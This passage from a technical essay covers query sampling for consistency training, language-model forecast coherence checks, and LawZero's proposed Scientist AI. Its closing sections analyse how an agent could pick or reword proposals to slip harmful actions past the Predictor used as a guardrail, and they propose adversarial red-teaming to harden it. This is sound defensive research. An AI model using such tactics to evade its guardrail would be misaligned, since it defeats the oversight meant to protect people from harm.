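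When both losses have the same correct solution, as in Mishra and colleagues' method with a known likelihood, the penalty weight mainly affects stability, and a value of 1 usually works for problems with few parameters. When the network has to compromise between the losses, a large weight can make it more coherent but less accurate. Joint training of marginalization models on magnets and digits worked best with small weights, which suggests starting low. If the consistency loss falls while the likelihood loss on new data rises, that is a sign the weight is too high.

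### Cycling and forgetting

Training can oscillate when a search selects the query with the largest error and the network's update to reduce that error increases another. In the example with residuals t and 3(t − 1), the worst error is smallest at t = 0.75. If each update reduces only the larger squared residual, with a step size of 0.05, t ends up cycling through approximately 0.97, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.71, and the worst error varies between 0.79 and 0.97. A step size of 0.005 keeps t between about 0.74 and 0.77, but learning is slower.

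Changing the training queries gradually also helps. *Self-adaptive weighting and sampling for physics-informed neural networks* (2025) draws new points in proportion to their squared residuals but replaces only a fraction of the old ones each time, to prevent oscillations. It also ensures that no point is more than 100 times as likely to be drawn as a point with the median squared residual. Without this limit, a point with a log residual of 6.9 would be almost 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a log residual of 0.1.

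A learned sampler such as the Teacher has to follow a target that changes as the main network improves, so it can cycle too. *A Residual Guided strategy with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) nevertheless argues for learning a distribution over high-residual regions, because methods that use momentary residuals directly are highly sensitive to noise.

Violations can also return after training moves to new data, as happened in Mishra and colleagues' sequence of regression problems. Replaying old data worked best there, and adding a penalty on weight changes helped little more. Replay also leaves the correct answer unchanged because it only adds datasets to the same loss, whereas a penalty on weight changes can pull the network away from that answer.

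For consistency training, this suggests storing the constraints that each search returns and including some of them in later batches. The network should periodically recompute their residuals so that the store doesn't fill with violations that training has already fixed.

### A mixture with fixed shares

A mixture can limit the damage from any one sampler. Suppose 50% of draws are uniform, 30% come from the forecast of deployment, and 20% come from a search. Writing u, p and s for the three distributions, training draws from

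q(c) = 0.5 · u(c) + 0.3 · p(c) + 0.2 · s(c)

As in the earlier half-and-half mixture, the fixed shares limit the importance weights. The weight for the uniform target, u(c)/q(c), is at most 1/0.5 = 2, and the weight for the deployment target, p(c)/q(c), is at most 1/0.3 (about 3.3). *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) shows more generally that if a target makes up a share α of the mixture, its weights never exceed 1/α.

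For example, suppose that of the 1,048,576 masks over 20 variables, users ask about 1,000 equally often and the search returns 100 equally often.

| Type of mask | Probability of drawing it | Weight for uniform target | Weight for deployment target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use, not found by the search | 0.0000005 | 2.0 | 0 |
| In use, not found by the search | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 3.3 |
| Not in use, found by the search | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0 |
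| In use and found by the search | 0.0023 | 0.0004 | 0.43 |

The density-ratio bound limits the average squared residual to at most twice the training loss over all masks and at most 3.3 times the training loss in deployment. Both limits hold however badly the search performs. If the search cycles or returns only noise, it wastes 20% of the draws, and the other 80% continue as before. The uniform share protects against violations that neither the forecast nor the search predicts, and the deployment share keeps searches for rare contradictions from crowding out common queries.

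Calculating the weights requires the probability that the search returns each query, which is usually unknown for a genetic algorithm or a gradient search. The bounds don't require this probability. Designers can train without weights and estimate the uniform and deployment averages separately, each from its own distribution's draws. They can also fix the number of queries from each source, for example at 50, 30 and 20 in every batch of 100. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that this is at least as good as choosing each query's source at random.

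With fixed shares, an update would contain only a fifth as many queries from the search as it could, even if the search were the best source of training queries. *Optimal mixture weights* similarly notes that, for estimation, a protected mixture is never much noisier than sampling from the target but can be much noisier than the best specialized sampler.

The search also adds computation to each update. If it scores ten candidates for each query it supplies, the average query takes 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 13 = 5 forward passes, two thirds more than with uniform sampling. If every query came from the search, the average would be more than four times that of uniform sampling.

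How large the protected share should be depends on how good the learned sampler is. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies a mixture with a share δ from a fixed distribution and the rest from a learned one. Its error bounds include a term of the form

a/δ + δ/(1 − δ)

where a grows with the learned distribution's error. This term is smallest at δ = √a/(1 + √a), which is 9% for a = 0.01 and 33% for a = 0.25. The analysis concerns estimating an average, not training a network, so these figures aren't recommendations. They do suggest starting with a large fixed share and reducing it if the learned sampler proves reliable.

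### Tuning on held-out queries

The 50/30/20 split is only an illustration. Training losses under different mixtures aren't comparable, so designers need test queries that don't depend on the sampler to find out whether another split would be better.

Before training, developers can set aside one set of constraints drawn uniformly and another drawn from recent logs. A query can appear in several constraints, so testing how well the network generalizes to new queries requires removing from training every constraint that contains a held-out query. The search and the replay memory must exclude the same constraints, because otherwise the search may find held-out queries and the network may be trained on them.

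To compare mixtures fairly, designers should give each the same computing time instead of the same number of updates. Based on the computing times above, 1,000 updates with the 50/30/20 mixture take as long as about 1,667 uniform updates of the same batch size. Designers should compare the average squared residual on both held-out sets. They should also compare the likelihood loss on held-out data to check whether the network is becoming more coherent but less accurate. They should decide in advance how to weigh these measures, for example by choosing the mixture with the lowest deployment residual among those that keep the uniform residual below a set limit.

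The results can indicate which share to change. If the residual is low on uniform queries but high on logged ones, the deployment share is probably too small or the forecast is out of date. If the search keeps finding large violations while both held-out averages stay low, the violations are rare, and a larger search share makes sense only if rare failures matter. If the held-out averages rise and fall each time the search restarts, making smaller changes to the training set will probably help more than changing the split.

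Random held-out queries will mostly miss rare violations, so designers also need to search for them separately during evaluation. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* similarly measures the largest residual on a dense grid of validation points, with more points where large residuals are most likely. A grid can't cover all the masks when there are many variables, so designers have to run a new search instead.

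Trying many mixtures on the same held-out queries gradually fits the choice of mixture to those queries. If designers compare 20 equally good mixtures, the one with the lowest measured residual will look better than it is. They should therefore keep a final set of queries out of training and tuning, and use it once, to test the network they choose.

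## Queries written as sentences

When the variables are statements in natural language, a person or a program has to write each query, along with the related queries that a constraint requires. One can draw a mask at random from a list of 2^N and compute the probability of drawing it, but no such list exists for questions like "Will it rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030?"

### Writing related questions

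No probability distribution can give every sentence in a language the same probability, because there are infinitely many sentences. Limiting the length makes equal probabilities possible, but most strings of words are nonsense. Even if only meaningful sentences were included, a fact with fifty common wordings would come up fifty times as often as a fact with one. In practice, the query distribution depends on the source of the questions, such as a news archive, a forecasting website or another language model.

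Constraints are also harder to get right for sentences than for masks. Removing a variable from a mask always gives another valid mask, and the product rule links the two. Negating a sentence means rewriting it, and the two probabilities must add up to 1 only if the new sentence is true exactly when the original is false. For example, "The company will make a profit in 2027" and "The company will make a loss in 2027" are both false if the company closes in 2026, so their probabilities needn't add up to 1.

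Paleka and colleagues check language models' forecasts against ten constraints, including these six:

| Constraint | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) · P(A given B) + P(not B) · P(A given not B) |

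The last two are the product and sum rules that the rain network broke. Each constraint involves only a few statements, so checking it takes little compute. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking whether a large set of answers is fully coherent is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answers to the news questions would usually have been "yes". To balance the answers better, the model changed key names and details in some questions. GPT-4o then wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations.

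Pairing questions at random produces strange combinations, such as SpaceX's future value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. So for constraints that combine questions, a language model rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each constraint. In another call, a language model rejected groups of questions that lacked the required logical relationship. These filters change the query distribution by removing many false constraints, but they also remove odd combinations on which a model might be badly inconsistent.

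Which questions go together can matter as much as how many there are. Andrews and Sarkar compared groups of eight questions about stock returns, four about single events and four about combinations. In "linked" groups, the combinations split one of the single events into all its parts, which adds an equation that the answers must satisfy. In "dispersed" groups, the combinations belonged to different events. Linking raised the profit a bettor could guarantee against the model by 0.001 per unit staked for questions about two stocks, and by 0.002 for questions about two days. The average profit on their basic set of 14 questions was 0.002. A query generator should therefore produce whole groups of questions whose answers must satisfy an equation.

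### Measuring a contradiction by betting

Paleka and colleagues treat each forecast as a price in an automated market. A trader can move the price from f to p and earns log(p/f) if the event happens or log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee across the related questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to "the candidate wins" and 0.6 to "the candidate does not win". The trader does best by moving these prices to about 0.4495 and 0.5505, which add up to 1. If the candidate wins, the trader loses about 0.106 on the first question and gains about 0.117 on the second. If the candidate doesn't win, the trader gains about 0.096 on the first and loses about 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way, which is the researchers' threshold for failing a check.

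The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. If the answers to a question and its negation are 0.89 and 0.01, their sum is also off from 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models using a simpler measure of profit and found averages from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

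### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table shows how strongly arbitrage violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

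| Constraint | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Conditional checks were the most informative, while negation checks could be misleading. The comparison covers only a small set of forecasters and leaves out those that did worse than chance. Part of the correlation also reflects general ability, since error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

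Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier scores across their 15 models. This correlation does not show that making a particular model more coherent would make it more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues' adjusted forecasts were not reliably more accurate than the originals.

ArbitrageForecaster writes a related question, gets the model's forecast for both, and returns the price to which the trader would move the first. The adjusted forecasts can still violate the constraint. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Adjusting the first two questions, each against its own paraphrase, gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. Applying the method repeatedly helped, especially for negation, but each repetition of a two-question check doubles the number of forecasts needed.

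For training, Paleka and colleagues suggest checking each question against a few randomly chosen constraints. They also suggest having an adversary write checks that it expects the model to fail.

### Training language models to be coherent

Learning to forecast doesn't remove all of these contradictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the same checks to the language model Qwen3-8B before and after using reinforcement learning to train it to forecast. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by a third for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for negation.

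Dragonevskiy shows why likelihood training can leave contradictions however much data it uses. Suppose half the authors in a collection of texts assert a claim and half deny it. The first group wrote 70% of the formal texts, and the second wrote 70% of the informal ones. A model that fits this collection perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. Style helps predict which group wrote a text, but a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. No model can minimize the likelihood loss and also give the claim the same probability in both contexts, so the choice of query distribution affects the result even for a network with unlimited capacity.

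Dragonevskiy trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty equal to the profit of the best bet against its answers. The bets compared the model's answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same statement in two formats (a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English). The model also learned facts with known answers. In two of the four runs in the first experiment, the model became coherent by losing accuracy. Some answers settled at 0.5, while others became confident and mutually consistent but bore little relation to the truth.

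A second experiment added a squared-error penalty on statements with known truth values. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, bets and known truth values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

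Eight of the ten runs passed a predefined stability test. A later comparison removed the bets but kept the penalty for known truth values. The penalty alone reduced the negation profit only to 0.118 and did not improve the results for the two formats, so the bets caused most of the improvement.

The benefit also extended to transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), which the bets didn't cover. Dragonevskiy suggests that this happened because the checks used the same vocabulary as the training statements. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method again removed nearly all negation violations, but in one of four runs, accuracy on facts fell to roughly chance.

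Another experiment tested whether an adversary could learn which bets to make. It chose from pools of four valid bets and four decoys, which can't guarantee a profit. One kind of decoy paired a statement with the negation of an unrelated one. By the end of training, the adversary placed about 75% of its budget on valid bets. The model became about as coherent as in the earlier experiment, but its accuracy on questions that chain several facts together was 73.5% instead of 91.4%. The adversary chose among bets built from templates, so the experiment doesn't show that it could write good questions itself.

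Some models can already answer coherently when they see the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding error. They suggest rewarding a model for the coherence of a whole set of answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for models that judge a scenario against several rules at once. It rewards the model when its combined verdict matches the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. Fine-tuning on consistent examples alone generalized poorly to new scenarios.

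"Consistency training" can also mean training a model to respond the same way to a request with and without flattery or jailbreak wording. This resembles a paraphrase constraint, but it concerns behavior and doesn't require answers to obey the rules of probability. A model could ignore flattery and still assign an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.2. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses self-consistency in another sense, training models to describe their own behavior accurately. In one experiment, a model's stated bias for an imaginary coin had to match the flips it generated.

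### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. It is intended to provide intelligence without goals of its own. Its central component, the Predictor, takes almost any statement, along with any conditions, and returns its probability. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) pairs the Predictor with a generator that proposes hypotheses and explanations for it to evaluate.

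The training data separate facts from claims. A web page that says the Earth is flat becomes a record that a particular source made this claim at a particular time. Whether the Earth is flat is a separate variable, which the Predictor has to infer. In principle, this solves the problem of the formal and informal authors, because the Predictor can learn that people make the claim more often in formal texts while giving the claim itself a single probability.

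Bengio and colleagues require the query generator to include the truth of a claim among the possible explanations whenever a source asserts it, so the record of the assertion also leads to a query about the world. They also require questions about harm to make up at least a fixed share of the query distribution over which the training loss is averaged. Fornasiere and colleagues add that training should include hypothetical questions, such as how probable an event would be if the Predictor gave a certain answer. The Predictor can then learn how its answers affect the world without being rewarded for steering the world.

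Bengio and colleagues describe training as driven by removing inconsistencies, and they expect the loss to penalize an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. They would average over several sampled explanations to improve on the network's direct answers.

The documents require the loss to be zero only for the correct Bayesian answers but give no formula for it. They also don't specify which constraints to sample, how to write the related statements, how large the share for harm should be, or how to divide that share among different harms. Any of the strategies for choosing queries could fill this gap, and the choice would affect which errors remain in a Predictor with limited capacity.

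### When an agent chooses the questions

One intended use of the Predictor is as a *guardrail*, a check on answers or actions before they take effect. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, and the probability if it releases nothing. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. If the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm, the user gets no answer. The same test can compare an AI agent's proposed action with a safe default action.

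Small inconsistencies can change the guardrail's decision. Suppose the estimated probability of harm is 0.02 if the agent acts and 0.01 if it doesn't. The log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 allows the action. If the first estimate is 0.04 when the same action is described differently, the rise is about 1.42 and the guardrail blocks it. The arbitrage measure for this disagreement is only about 0.004, so it would pass Paleka and colleagues' check. The disagreement is clear from the log residual, which is 0.69.

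An agent under review decides which actions to propose and often how to describe them. If approval helps it complete its tasks, training can teach it to favor proposals that the guardrail approves, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Logs of past use contain proposals from earlier agents, which may have been less capable or had less practice with the guardrail, so they can understate how often the guardrail will misjudge future queries.

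Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor becomes accurate under the distribution of queries in deployment, but acknowledge that it may still be overconfident on rare ones. An agent that looks for those errors can make them common. Reserving a share of training for questions about harm limits the average error on those questions, but the error on a rare one can still be large.

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much the choice of proposals matters. In it, a chatbot causes severe harm only if a guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error has an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors is 10^−20000. They offer this as a rough illustration, and their safety theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the chatbot can choose each message from 2,000 alternatives, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrongly approved,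 the chance that every step has at least one such alternative is 99.998%.

The chatbot would still have to find those alternatives, either by trying them or by predicting the guardrail's answers. If it can submit only five alternatives at each step and can't predict the answers, the chance that it succeeds at every step falls to about 10^−13000. Limiting repeated attempts is therefore a valuable defense, though it doesn't stop an agent that has a copy of the guardrail or a good model of it. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the Predictor from their argument, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem.

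### Training on proposals from strong agents

To include these difficult queries in training, designers could ask the strongest available agents for proposals, reward some of the agents for getting harmful actions approved, and add the resulting proposals to the training queries. A consistency loss makes this easier, because computing it doesn't require knowing whether a proposed action would really cause harm. The adversary in Dragonevskiy's experiments and the search for chess positions suggest that looking for contradictions can find more serious ones than random sampling does.

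This should make the guardrail harder to fool, but it gives only a weak guarantee about agents that behave differently from those in training. Suppose a new agent uses a certain kind of proposal 10% of the time, but only one training query in a million was of that kind. By the density-ratio bound, a training loss of 10⁻⁶ still allows an average squared residual of 1 on those proposals. The new agent can also adapt to the finished guardrail, whereas the training proposals targeted earlier versions. Repeating the process with each new version helps, but errors may remain even when the search finds none.

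If a guardrail gives a dangerous action a 0.1% chance of harm however the agent describes it, its estimates are consistent but too low, so consistency training won't correct them. Training also needs some proposals with known outcomes, for example from simulations, controlled tests or past incidents.

Scientist AI requires the training-query distribution to stay the same when certain equally probable future outcomes trade places, so that training doesn't favor one outcome over another. An agent's proposals aim at particular outcomes, so adding them to the training queries could break this symmetry unless designers also add the swapped versions. Training also can't reward or penalize the Predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Observations from deployment can enter only as ordinary data for a later training run. Searching for inconsistent answers before deployment fits this rule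 more easily than collecting proposals that got past the guardrail and caused harm.

Designers can test the reply by training the guardrail on proposals from all but the strongest agent, then letting that agent try to get harmful actions past the guardrail in a sandbox, with as many attempts as it would have in deployment. If the guardrail wrongly approves 0.1% of harmful proposals from the training agents but 5% from the held-out agent, its protection doesn't carry over well to a stronger agent. A small difference would be encouraging, but the next agent may surpass the held-out agent by more than the held-out agent surpassed the others.
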